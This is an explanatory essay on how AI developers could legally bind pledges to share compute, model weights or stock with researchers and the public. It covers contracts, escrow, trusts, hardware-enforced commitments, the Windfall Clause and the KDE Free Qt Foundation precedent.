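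The size of Anthropic's computing commitments depends on what is counted. A confidential draft of its prospectus listed at least $518bn in commitments with six partners over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807bn, which includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen. The company's own total, which came in November, was $895.4bn, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That excludes another $150bn to $175bn that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Eight days later, an amended filing raised the total to $900.9bn, of which $70.7bn is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic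 Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

| Possible meaning of "our compute" | Total | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill for the first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | $8.95bn | $90m |
| Payments due in the year to September 2027 (Observer) | $70.7bn | $707m |
| Planned spending with six partners (CNA) | $518bn | $5.2bn |
| Named contracts (Kahawatungu) | $637bn | $6.4bn |
| Firm and potential spending (IBTimes UK) | $807bn | $8.1bn |
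| Purchase commitments and leases (Observer) | $900.9bn | $9.0bn |
| November total plus arrangements with no fixed amount (National Law Review) | $1,045bn–$1,070bn | about $10.6bn |

The first two rows cover six months and a year, while the others cover many years, some up to 2045. A developer that promised "1% of our compute" without saying more could defend any of these figures.

A pledge set as a share of contracted spending can also shrink. CNA reported that the draft prospectus included deals with Elon Musk's xAI worth up to $84.5bn that were largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. If those deals ended early, a 1% pledge could shrink by as much as $845m without anyone breaking it. A share of the computing power the developer uses each year is easier to audit and grows with the business, but researchers can't know in advance how much they will get.

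### What a tenant can give away

Pellworth rents its machines, so it can pass on only the rights its contract gives it. If the contract covers only Pellworth's own staff and work, announcing that a university can use the machines doesn't give the university the right to do so. Standard cloud terms commonly forbid customers from reselling or sublicensing the service. A company that spends billions can negotiate different terms if it asks for them.

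American law distinguishes leasing equipment from buying a cloud service. Under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted for leases of goods, a transfer may take effect even if the lease forbids it. The owner can then claim damages, ask a court to stop the transfer or, if the lease treats the transfer as a default, cancel the lease. A university that received chips through such a transfer could lose them in the middle of an experiment. A cloud customer usually has even less to transfer, because it has only a contractual right to a service, not to a particular machine.

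The chips a single developer uses can belong to different companies. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses under their agreements, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. UA.News also described a deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. A research council that wanted a right to those chips, rather than just a promise from Anthropic, would need agreement from the company that owns them and probably from its lenders.

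A developer that rents computing power can give it away only for as long as its contracts last. CNA reported that Anthropic's spending commitments to Google run to July 2033 and those to Amazon to April 2036. A thirty-year promise of computing power would therefore depend on contracts not yet signed.

Pellworth could deal with this by running the researchers' jobs itself, if its contracts allow work for outsiders, or by giving them access to its models as it does for customers. A more secure option would be to name the research council in the cloud contract from the start and let the council use 2% of the capacity directly. The provider might readily accept this if hours used by researchers still counted towards the minimum that Pellworth must pay for. Anthropic has to pay Google the difference if its spending falls short, and on similar terms Pellworth's provider would be paid regardless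 of who used the chips.

### Shares instead of compute

A developer can also give the public a stake in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, according to a company blog post quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

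Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1tn on the shares then outstanding and $1.5tn including shares it may have to issue later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On paper, the 5% stake would be worth $55bn at the lower valuation and $75bn at the higher one. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), published shortly before the listing, put the stake at around $70bn. Even the lowest figure is more than eight times the $6.4bn that 1% of the named compute contracts would be worth.

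The formula for adding shares has a gap much like the one in OpenAI's 20%. If Anthropic's value triples from the baseline and each 50% rise is measured from the last milestone, the company passes two milestones (at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline) and may add 4%. If each rise is instead half the baseline, it passes four and may add 8%. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether there would be a ceiling. Nobody could insist on either reading, because the additions are at the board's discretion.

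The more serious weakness is that Anthropic plans to wholly own the fund, which would be a limited liability company. Moving shares into it would give the public nothing until the fund pays out, and Business Today found no timetable for that. Anthropic could presumably change the fund's purpose or take the shares back, unless the fund's rules restrict it.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed that every leading American AI developer put 5% of its shares into a public fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6bn at its March 2026 valuation. Talks about the proposal were at an early stage, a deal might have needed an act of Congress, and no other developer had indicated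 it would take part.

A government that held such shares would have a stockholder's legal rights, which the public lacks in Anthropic's fund. The payments to individuals might be modest. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that a public fund take 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies. His office valued that stake at $7tn and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. On the same assumptions, a 5% stake would pay each person about $100 a year.

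If a developer thrives, its shares are probably worth more to the public than a small percentage of its compute, and a fund can spend the money from them on anything. But Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu, so a fund that held its shares would have to sell some before it could spend anything. Researchers who wanted chips would then have to buy them at a market price that a boom had pushed up. A right to compute is better for them in this one respect, because it gives them the same number of hours whatever the price.

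If the developer fails, shareholders are paid after every creditor, so five per cent of an insolvent Pellworth would be worth nothing. A university with a binding contract for chip-hours would at least have a claim for damages. After the secured lenders had taken their $24bn, Pellworth would have $6bn left for $20bn of unsecured debts, so the university might recover 30 cents on the dollar before the costs of the bankruptcy.

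A fund can reduce this danger by gradually selling its shares while the company is doing well and buying other investments. Alaska's fund similarly invests the state's oil income in a broad range of assets. A government that keeps its whole stake gains a financial reason to rescue the company, as a reader commented below the Tom's Hardware article, and perhaps to regulate it gently.

### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

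Engineers have proposed enforcing some promises in hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a sealed enclosure that would hold an AI chip and a second processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could check each job against a set of rules and block any that broke them. The parties could give the power to change the rules to the chip's owner, to a regulator or to several governments acting together.

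The report lists binding commitments as a possible use. An owner could install a rule with an end date and give up the power to change it before then. For example, a rule on Pellworth's chips might reserve two hours in every hundred until the end of 2030 for jobs that carry the research council's digital signature. The guarantee processor would count the hours. If the council had submitted enough jobs and Pellworth had not run them, the processor would block Pellworth's own work until the council had received the hours it missed.

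The council would also need proof that the rule was in force. Each guarantee processor would hold a secret key for signing statements that nobody else could forge. The council would send the processor a random number, and it would return a signed statement containing that number, the current rule, the rule's end date and the hours supplied so far. Because the number would be new each time, Pellworth couldn't answer with an old statement. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe the key and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

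The proof would cover only chips that have the device. Pellworth could show the council 1,000 locked chips and run 99,000 ordinary ones elsewhere, so the council would still need a reliable list of all the company's chips. The lock would also need a clock that the owner couldn't set forward to 2031.

Software updates create another difficulty. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update perhaps every three months to keep working. These updates would let engineers repair security flaws during a long commitment, but whoever controlled them might also be able to remove the rule. The lock would hold for its full term only if the owner couldn't approve such a change alone.

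The complete device was still a proposal when the report appeared in April 2025. The report expressed confidence that some version could work, but said early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules. Several technical problems remained. The enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments, and everyone relying on it would need to trust the factories that made it. Nvidia already sold chips that could encrypt work in progress, but the protection didn't yet extend to jobs spread over several chips, which is how developers train large models.

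Even a perfect lock would mainly stop Pellworth from running its own jobs on the chips. It wouldn't ensure that Pellworth paid the electricity bill or switched the chips on. If Pellworth ran out of money, the locked chips might sit idle, which would reduce their value to its creditors without giving researchers any computing time. And since Pellworth rents most of its chips, their owners would have to accept the lock first.

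Petrie and colleagues come closest to a transfer of benefit with what they call controlled deployment. A developer's model would run on locked chips controlled by another country. That country could use the model privately and its access couldn't be revoked, but it couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The lock would protect the developer, while the other country would benefit because it had the chips and could afford to run them.

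## Contracts, licences and escrow

Without such chips, anyone who wants to hold a developer to its promise has to go to court, where a judge will usually look for a contract. A post on a company's website is rarely a contract because, like Pellworth's, it names no other party and nobody has given anything in return for the promise. The company can also change the post whenever it likes, so the post commits it to very little.

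In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of its best-known promises, which was to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle models with dangerous capabilities. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company might reasonably think that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. Some employees may have joined Anthropic, and some customers may have chosen Claude, partly because of the pledge, but the published policy gave none of them a veto over dropping it.

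Making the promise to a government adds political pressure but does not necessarily create a legal right. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

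OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average here as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

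These scores measure what the companies disclosed, which may be very different from what they did. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it for fear of helping thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The study therefore can't establish how many companies broke their commitments. It does show how little outsiders could check, since nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out. There was also no penalty for ignoring them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and considered the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

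### How a promise becomes a contract

The surest way to make a promise binding is to give it in exchange for something. Suppose a university agrees to test a developer's models for security flaws, and the developer agrees in return to give the university a copy of each model's weights after five years. If the developer refuses, the university can sue for damages and, in some cases, for the copy itself. Courts rarely ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value. English courts will even accept a token payment of £1, while American courts are more likely to reject a token payment made only to create the appearance of a bargain. English law also allows a company to bind itself by deed, a formal signed document that is binding even if the company receives nothing in return.

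A promise to a charity can bind an American company even if the company gets nothing in return. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that courts don't have to follow, says such a promise can bind if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Under section 90(2), charitable pledges bind without proof that anyone acted on them. However, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for AI developers to share extreme profits, notes that California and New York still require such proof.

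The Restatement gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate has to pay the rest. An English court reached the opposite result on similar facts in *In re Hudson* (1885). The donor had promised £20,000 to a church fund in five instalments and died after paying three. The fund could not recover the other two because it had given nothing in return. A developer making a charitable pledge under English law should therefore use a deed.

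Pellworth's website promise names no charity, so it probably doesn't count as a charitable pledge. A letter promising the weights to a particular research library would have a better chance. Since Pellworth has its head office in California, the library should keep proof that it hired an archivist or bought storage because of the letter. Even then, section 90 lets a court limit the remedy as justice requires, so the library might recover its expenses but not the weights.

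Two parties can also make a contract to benefit a third. Suppose Pellworth and its cloud provider agree that a research council will receive 2% of Pellworth's chip-hours. Under American law, the council can sue if the parties intended to give it that right, but someone who would only have benefited incidentally, such as a company selling software to the council's researchers, cannot. California's Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that an outsider can sue only if benefiting it was a motivating purpose of the contract and letting it sue fits the contract's aims. Members of the general public will rarely pass this test.

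England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider sue if the contract says so, or if a term is meant to benefit them and the contract doesn't show that the parties intended to prevent them from enforcing it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but they need not exist yet. Pellworth could therefore give rights to "any British university with an AI safety laboratory", including universities founded later.

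In both countries, the original parties can often change the contract until the beneficiary has accepted or relied on it. The research council should therefore accept it in writing on the first day, and the contract should forbid changes without the council's consent. The council should also check for a term, common in commercial contracts, that allows only the parties to enforce the contract.

### What a court would award

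Damages are supposed to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. This works fairly well for compute. If Pellworth withheld a year's 17.5 million chip-hours, the council could buy them elsewhere at, say, $3 each and claim about $52.5m. Damages are less useful in a shortage, when the council might not find enough connected chips at any price.

Damages are a poor remedy when a developer breaks a promise to keep model weights. Suppose Pellworth deletes a seven-year-old model that a university was about to study. The university can't know what its experiments would have found, and they would probably have earned it nothing. It might recover the money it spent preparing, but American courts don't usually award damages for losses that are too uncertain. Most of the benefit would have gone to other researchers and the public, who have no claim. If keeping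 the model were embarrassing or expensive, Pellworth might prefer to delete the weights and pay damages.

The contract could instead fix the damages in advance, such as $50m for each model that Pellworth deletes. American courts generally enforce such a term if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. English courts refuse to enforce it if the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance. The university should record how it arrived at the figure, for example from the cost of training a comparable model.

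A court can also order a party to do what it promised, usually when money would be an inadequate substitute. Weights suit such an order because no other file can replace them, and handing over a copy is a single act that a judge can easily check. A judge can also forbid Pellworth to delete a file, but the university has to learn of the plan in time to seek the order.

An order to supply compute for years would be harder to get. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket company keep a loss-making shop open, although its lease required this. The judges were worried about supervising a business through repeated hearings. A court might have the same worry about supervising thousands of research jobs, with arguments over priority, faulty chips and late starts. It would probably be more willing to order Pellworth to pay for replacement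 computing hours.

The parties can state in the contract that damages would be inadequate and that they want a court to order performance. Delaware judges often give weight to such a term. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, argues that the term might be worth including in England even if a court ignored it, because it could deter a breach. The post adds that an English court will not order performance of a deed for which the other side gave nothing, or force a company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith. If Pellworth promised its weights to a university and then sold exclusive rights to a buyer who knew nothing of the promise, the university might have to settle for damages.

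### Deceptive-practice law as a substitute

Even without a contract, a regulator may be able to act on a misleading promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has brought many cases against companies that broke their privacy policies. It could make a similar argument if customers had chosen a Pellworth model because the company promised to keep it available, though a promise only to store the weights would matter to fewer customers.

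Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. California's Unfair Competition Law allows private claims, but only by someone who lost money or property because of the practice. A researcher who paid Pellworth nothing would usually have to persuade the state attorney general to sue.

Deceptive-practice law also punishes deception rather than a change of mind. A regulator would have a strong case if Pellworth deleted its old models while its website still promised to keep them. The case would be much weaker if Pellworth had meant the promise when it made it, and later announced that it would not apply to future models. The law is therefore better at keeping a company's public statements accurate than at making it keep weights for thirty years.

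### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed the most detailed contract for sharing the gains from AI, the Windfall Clause. A developer that signed it would have to donate part of its profits if they reached a very large share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The developer would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

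The payments would work like income tax bands. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a developer that makes $5tn before tax in 2060, assuming world output of $268tn that year.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | Owed on a $5tn profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268bn |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12bn on the next $2,412bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464bn on the last $2,320bn |
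| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profit is below this band |

The developer would owe $488.12bn, just under 10% of its profit. Since each rate applies only to the profit within its band, earning an extra dollar never makes the developer poorer. When the proposal appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits would have put it above the lowest band.

A court would probably treat the Clause as binding. If the distributor took on duties of its own, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the developer's gifts, the deal would be an ordinary exchange. Otherwise, the developer's promise might still be binding as a charitable pledge.

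A stockholder might object that the directors had given away too much. Delaware courts allow reasonable corporate gifts and have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. The Clause could exceed that limit in a very profitable year, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the Clause to stock options, which may cost a company little when it grants them but later turn out to be worth billions.

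O'Keefe and colleagues put that expected cost at $649m. They assume a 1% chance that the developer would owe $488bn every year from 2060 onwards, and cut the value of each payment by 10% for every year of delay from 2019. The more usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year gives about $1.1bn. The start date matters far more than the method. If the same payments began ten years after signing, the expected cost would be about $20.7bn by the usual method. A developer that expects a windfall soon would therefore have much less reason to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the chance to get signatures may pass.

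Developers could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary or paying them out as dividends. The Clause could address the use of subsidiaries by counting the whole corporate group's profits together, and Delaware law requires a company to take account of its debts before paying dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues add that such manoeuvres might breach the duty to perform a contract in good faith, but *England & Wales & Windfalls*, from the same series as the post on remedies, raises concerns about relying on such duties in English law.

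Selling the technology is a more serious danger. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a developer would want full value for what it sold, and that the price would count as profit under the Clause. This works if everyone already knows what the technology is worth. But suppose a developer sold it early for a profit of $600bn, in a year when world output was $268tn. The developer would owe 1% of its profit above $268bn (0.1% of world output), or about $3.3bn. If the buyer later made $5tn a year, the buyer would owe nothing, while the developer would have owed $488bn a year if it had kept the technology.

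The distributor might then struggle to win much in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that a judge could dismiss the chance of a windfall as "remote speculation" until shortly before it happened. The developer would also have a strong incentive to break the contract. If it owed $488bn and the distributor had a 90% chance of winning the full amount, refusing to pay would save the developer $48.8bn on average, before legal costs and damage to its reputation. The problem is worst when the developer sells early and smaller once a payment is due, because the distributor can then sue for a fixed debt without having to prove a loss.

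The post suggests letting independent experts value the lost payments, although a developer would probably insist on experts who doubted that a windfall was coming. It also suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash. An English court might order the developer to hand over shares that the distributor couldn't buy elsewhere.

Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed the Clause, which would leave the more public-spirited developers short of capital. Paying the distributor in shares might also help with this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay this way and still offer new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on profits. They concede that the Clause may not be worth adopting if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

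Other critics would rather tax a windfall. A tax has more democratic legitimacy and governments are better at collecting money, but each government would probably spend most of the revenue on its own citizens. A company earning more than 1% of world output might also be powerful enough to defeat any attempt at enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court, but these terms would help only if the company still obeyed judges.

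The Clause costs nothing unless the developer becomes extremely rich, whereas Pellworth would have to store weights and supply chip-hours in bad years too. Pellworth's directors couldn't defend its promise by saying that it would probably never cost anything. The Clause also largely avoids the problem of insolvency, because a company with windfall profits can usually pay its debts, but a promise to keep weights may matter most when the developer is failing.

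Unlike 10% of a profit, 10% of a model's weights is useless to a distributor, so Pellworth would have to decide which models to hand over and when. Paying too much is also easier to correct than publishing a dangerous model by mistake.

### Qt and the licence held in reserve

A developer can grant a licence now that the recipient agrees not to use unless a particular event occurs. The best-known example in free software concerns Qt, a toolkit for building applications with windows and buttons. KDE, a community that makes free desktop software, depends on Qt and feared that Qt's owner, Trolltech, might stop publishing a free version. In 1998 Trolltech and KDE's legal association set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation to protect KDE's access.

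The KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) with The Qt Company, a later owner of Qt, gives the Foundation a permanent and irrevocable right to publish Qt under a very permissive licence. The right automatically extends to each new free version, but the Foundation agrees not to use the right until a trigger occurs.

The main trigger is twelve months without an important new release of the free edition. The Foundation can also act if twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt without a matching free edition, or publishes unfinished code without a free licence. The Foundation must then give at least three months' notice, during which the company can stop the process by fixing the problem. The company can therefore hold back a free edition for about fifteen months before it loses control, unless the Foundation's board votes unanimously to act sooner.

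The Foundation's board decides whether to send the notice. The company and KDE each appoint two voting members, but KDE says its votes decide a tie, so the company can't block the notice by voting against it. Under the agreement, money would be an inadequate remedy, and the Foundation can ask a court to enforce the trigger terms if the company resists. Norwegian law governs the agreement.

The arrangement has survived several changes of owner. Nokia bought Trolltech and signed a new agreement in 2009. Digia bought Qt in 2012, signed a letter accepting the existing terms, and made its own agreement the next year. It later transferred Qt to The Qt Company, now Qt Group, which made its own agreement in 2015. The agreement helps by forbidding the owner to transfer its copyrights in a way that would defeat the Foundation's rights, unless the new owner accepts the agreement first.

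Owners also had a commercial reason to sign. Qt Group tells developers and customers in *The KDE Free Qt Foundation* that the guarantee creates trust. A new owner that rejected it might have lost unpaid volunteers who improved the product. KDE says the agreements would also remain valid in a bankruptcy, but none of these owners went bankrupt while holding Qt, so Qt's history doesn't test that claim.

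The agreement allows a delay of twelve months, which would be long enough to hurt KDE badly. OSnews' *New Qt releases possibly restricted to paying customers for 12 months* recounts that in January 2020 The Qt Company decided to give its long-term-support releases, which receive fixes for longer than usual, only to paying customers. That April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), who represented KDE on the Foundation's board, warned in *Qt, Open Source and corona* that the company was considering restricting every release to paying customers for the first twelve months. The company had said it needed more short-term revenue because of the pandemic.

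KDE developers also disagreed about which releases triggered the deadline, even though the clause set a definite number of months. By January 2022 Qt 6.2 was free, but the company had kept newer releases in the older 5.15 series for paying customers. One developer thought the agreement allowed this because it didn't deal specifically with major versions. Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, read it as covering every release, which would give the company until 4 March to publish Qt 5.15.3.

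### A release clause for Pellworth

The Foundation could rely mainly on a licence because most of Qt's code was already public. Pellworth's weights are secret, so a research archive would need a copy as well as permission to use it. Pellworth could provide the copy through escrow, by depositing it with a neutral agent who hands it over when a stated event occurs. The main terms might read:

> Pellworth grants the Archive, from today, a permanent licence to run and study each Released Model and to let approved researchers do so. The Archive may use the licence for a model only if (a) the model is more than five years old and Pellworth has refused an approved researcher access to its weights, or left the request unanswered for 60 days; (b) Pellworth has failed two monthly storage checks in a row for that model; or (c) Pellworth has served no customers for 60 days. The Archive must then give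 30 days' notice. If Pellworth corrects the failure within that time, the agent will keep the copy.

The contract would define a Released Model as one that at least 100 customers could use, and would name the panel that approves researchers. The clause doesn't mention a bankruptcy filing, because American bankruptcy law often blocks terms that a filing would trigger. Pellworth's lenders would have to agree to the arrangement, since they already have a claim on the weights.

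Placing a copy of the weights in escrow gives thieves a second target. Pellworth can reduce this risk by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among three independent holders, so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing. If the key is 7, for example, Pellworth picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a straight line on a graph starting at height 7. It gives each holder one of the line's heights at one, two and three steps along, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two holders can see that the line rises by 3 per step and work back to 7. A single holder has only one point, and a line through it could start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single holder from narrowing down the key.

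If each holder independently had a 1% chance of losing its number to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least two would do so is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

Pellworth would have to issue new numbers every year so that a thief couldn't collect them gradually. The holders should also use different buildings, staff and software, because one flaw shared by all three would make the calculation far too optimistic. The split key gives no protection once the agent has released and decrypted the weights, so the archive would need strong security of its own.

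A deposit can also be useless by the time anyone needs it. Pellworth might send the wrong version, leave out the code that runs it, or forget to deposit new models. The contract should require a complete deposit before each model's public release. The agent would test the copy against Pellworth's public service, as the auditor does for the storage checks. It would repeat the test every year and ask Pellworth for updated code if the old code no longer ran. If Pellworth failed to make a deposit, the agent would have nothing to release, but the archive could ask a court to order the deposit. That order would be much simpler to enforce than one to supply compute for years.

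Pellworth and the archive might still disagree about whether a trigger had occurred. The contract should therefore define "access" as the ability to run the weights and inspect them for an agreed number of hours. The storage checks are easier to judge, but Pellworth might blame a failed check on a broken network connection, so the clause requires two failures in a row.

If Pellworth objected to a release, a named arbitrator could decide within 30 days, and the agent would keep the file in the meantime. Because Pellworth might try to delay the hearing, the contract could require the agent to let the archive run the model at a secure site, without taking a copy away, if there was no decision by the deadline. If the arbitrator later sided with Pellworth, the agent could end this access. Publishing the weights should require a separate decision about safety, because publication is irreversible.

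An escrow agent can hold money to buy chip-hours, since it can't store the hours themselves. At $3 an hour, Pellworth would need to deposit about $52.5m to cover a year of its 2% promise. If the auditor reported a shortfall, the agent would buy the missing hours from another provider and Pellworth would have to refill the fund. A fixed deposit would buy only half as many hours if the price doubled, so Pellworth should also top up the fund each quarter to cover the promised hours at the current market price.

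## Trusts over weights or computing power

The two sides to an escrow contract can agree to change it, but a trust is harder to undo. Once Pellworth has transferred an asset to a trustee, the trustee owns it but may use it only for the purpose written in the trust deed. If the trustee misused the weights, for example by selling them and keeping the money, a court could remove the trustee and order it to compensate for the loss. The court could often also recover the weights from whoever received them.

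The deed should say that the trust is irrevocable. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, the person who creates a trust (the settlor) can normally revoke it unless the deed expressly rules this out. California and Delaware have their own statutes, and California's has the same rule. Under English law, the settlor normally cannot revoke a trust unless the deed allows it.

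### Intention, purpose and transfer

A charitable trust in California requires an intention to create a trust, trust property and a charitable purpose, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The owner must also transfer the property to the trustee, unless the owner declares itself the trustee.

To create a trust, a developer must intend to take on a legal duty. Pellworth promises on its website to keep its weights, but nothing there suggests that it has given up its freedom to use them as it likes. Courts are also reluctant to enforce an unfinished gift by treating it as a trust. In the English case *Jones v. Lock* (1865), a father put a £900 cheque into his baby's hand, said it was for the child, and died a few days later. The court found no trust, because he had meant to make a gift and had never completed it. A developer that announces a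 donation of weights but never delivers them would probably be in the same position.

A trust's purpose must be lawful and possible to achieve. Storing weights is normally both, but a trustee could not keep a model that a court or regulator had ordered it to destroy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures.

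The deed should also specify what the trustee must do. If it said only that the trustee held the weights "for the public benefit", the trustee could reasonably sell them to the highest bidder and spend the money on hospitals.

Pellworth could create a trust without moving any files by declaring in writing that it now holds certain weights as trustee. This is quick and cheap, but an independent trustee is safer, because Pellworth would be guarding the weights against its own commercial interests and an outsider might struggle to tell the trust's copies from the company's.

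### Weights as trust property

A trustee has to own something, and with copyright in weights unsettled, that would mainly be a trade secret.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research data on pesticides and objected when the agency wanted to use and disclose the data. In its reasoning, the Court noted that an owner can assign a trade secret and that a trade secret can be the property of a trust. The case is therefore good authority for a trust over secret weights.

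The judgment also confirms that disclosure to people with no duty of secrecy ends the right, so after a leak the trustee would still have a working file but no trade secret. A trade secret must also have economic value because others don't know it, and Pellworth's oldest models might fail that test once free models were better in every way. In either case, researchers could still use the trustee's copy, but the trustee could no longer earn much by licensing it.

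English judges have generally refused to treat confidential information as property. Parliament passed an Act in 2025 that allows some digital assets to count as property even if they fit neither traditional category, but the reform was aimed mainly at assets that only one person can control at a time, such as crypto-tokens, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights. A trustee in England should therefore own the drive that stores the weights and hold an enforceable licence to use them, because English law recognises both the drive and the licence as property.

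Pellworth also has to decide what to transfer. If it hands over the only copy of a retired model, it can't secretly delete or sell the file, but a fire or a lost encryption key could make the model permanently unusable. Pellworth would also need the trustee's permission to run the model.

Handing over one of several copies avoids both problems, though owning a drive doesn't automatically give the trustee the right to use the secrets stored on it. Pellworth could also still sell the rights to someone who objected to the archive. It could prevent this by transferring the trade secret and any copyright to the trustee and taking back a licence to serve its customers. But the company would then lose the model's full value, and its lenders would be unlikely to agree to that while the model still earned money.

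A reasonable compromise for an old model is for the trustee to hold on trust a complete copy, the code that runs it, and a permanent licence to run it, study it and let approved researchers do the same. The deed could identify each model by the fingerprint that Pellworth published for its storage checks, to prevent later disputes about which version was meant.

A trust can't cover future models, because it can't hold property that doesn't exist yet. In *Brainard v. Commissioner* (1937), an investor declared in December 1927 that he would hold his share-trading profits from the next year in trust for his family. A federal appeals court held that this created no trust at the time, since there were no profits yet. A declaration covering "every model we release" would likewise create no trust over a model that Pellworth hadn't trained. Pellworth would have to sign a contract with the trustee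 to add each new model on release, and then add it.

Trusts have also attracted interest as a way to control training data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national data trust that would collect material from the internet, license it to commercial developers and take a share of their revenue. The money would support the people whose work trained the models. The trustees would represent a range of views in society and report regularly to the legislature, an arrangement that would also suit a trust over weights.

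Ownership would be a weaker basis for the data trust, because other people hold the copyright in much of the material and anyone can collect it from the web. Chan and colleagues therefore rely on checks of what developers train on, incentives and possible regulation to make companies use the trust. Secret weights are much easier to control, since the developer has the only copies and can choose to hand them over. The paper also describes trustees as acting for the "trustors", but a trustee's duty is normally to the beneficiaries or the purpose, so under a deed for public research, Pellworth's trustee shouldn't favour Pellworth.

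### Chips, leases and future hours

Computing power is harder to put in trust because Pellworth owns so little of it.

| What Pellworth has | Can a trustee hold it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Yes | They wear out and need power, space and staff |
| A lease of chips | Yes, if the chips' owner agrees | It ends when the lease expires or the rent goes unpaid |
| A cloud contract | Usually only if the provider agrees | The provider owes a service and no particular machine |
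| A public promise of future hours | No | There is no property yet |
| A contract promising the trustee future hours | Yes, as a claim against Pellworth | It is worth only what Pellworth can deliver or pay |
| Money to buy hours | Yes | Prices may rise |

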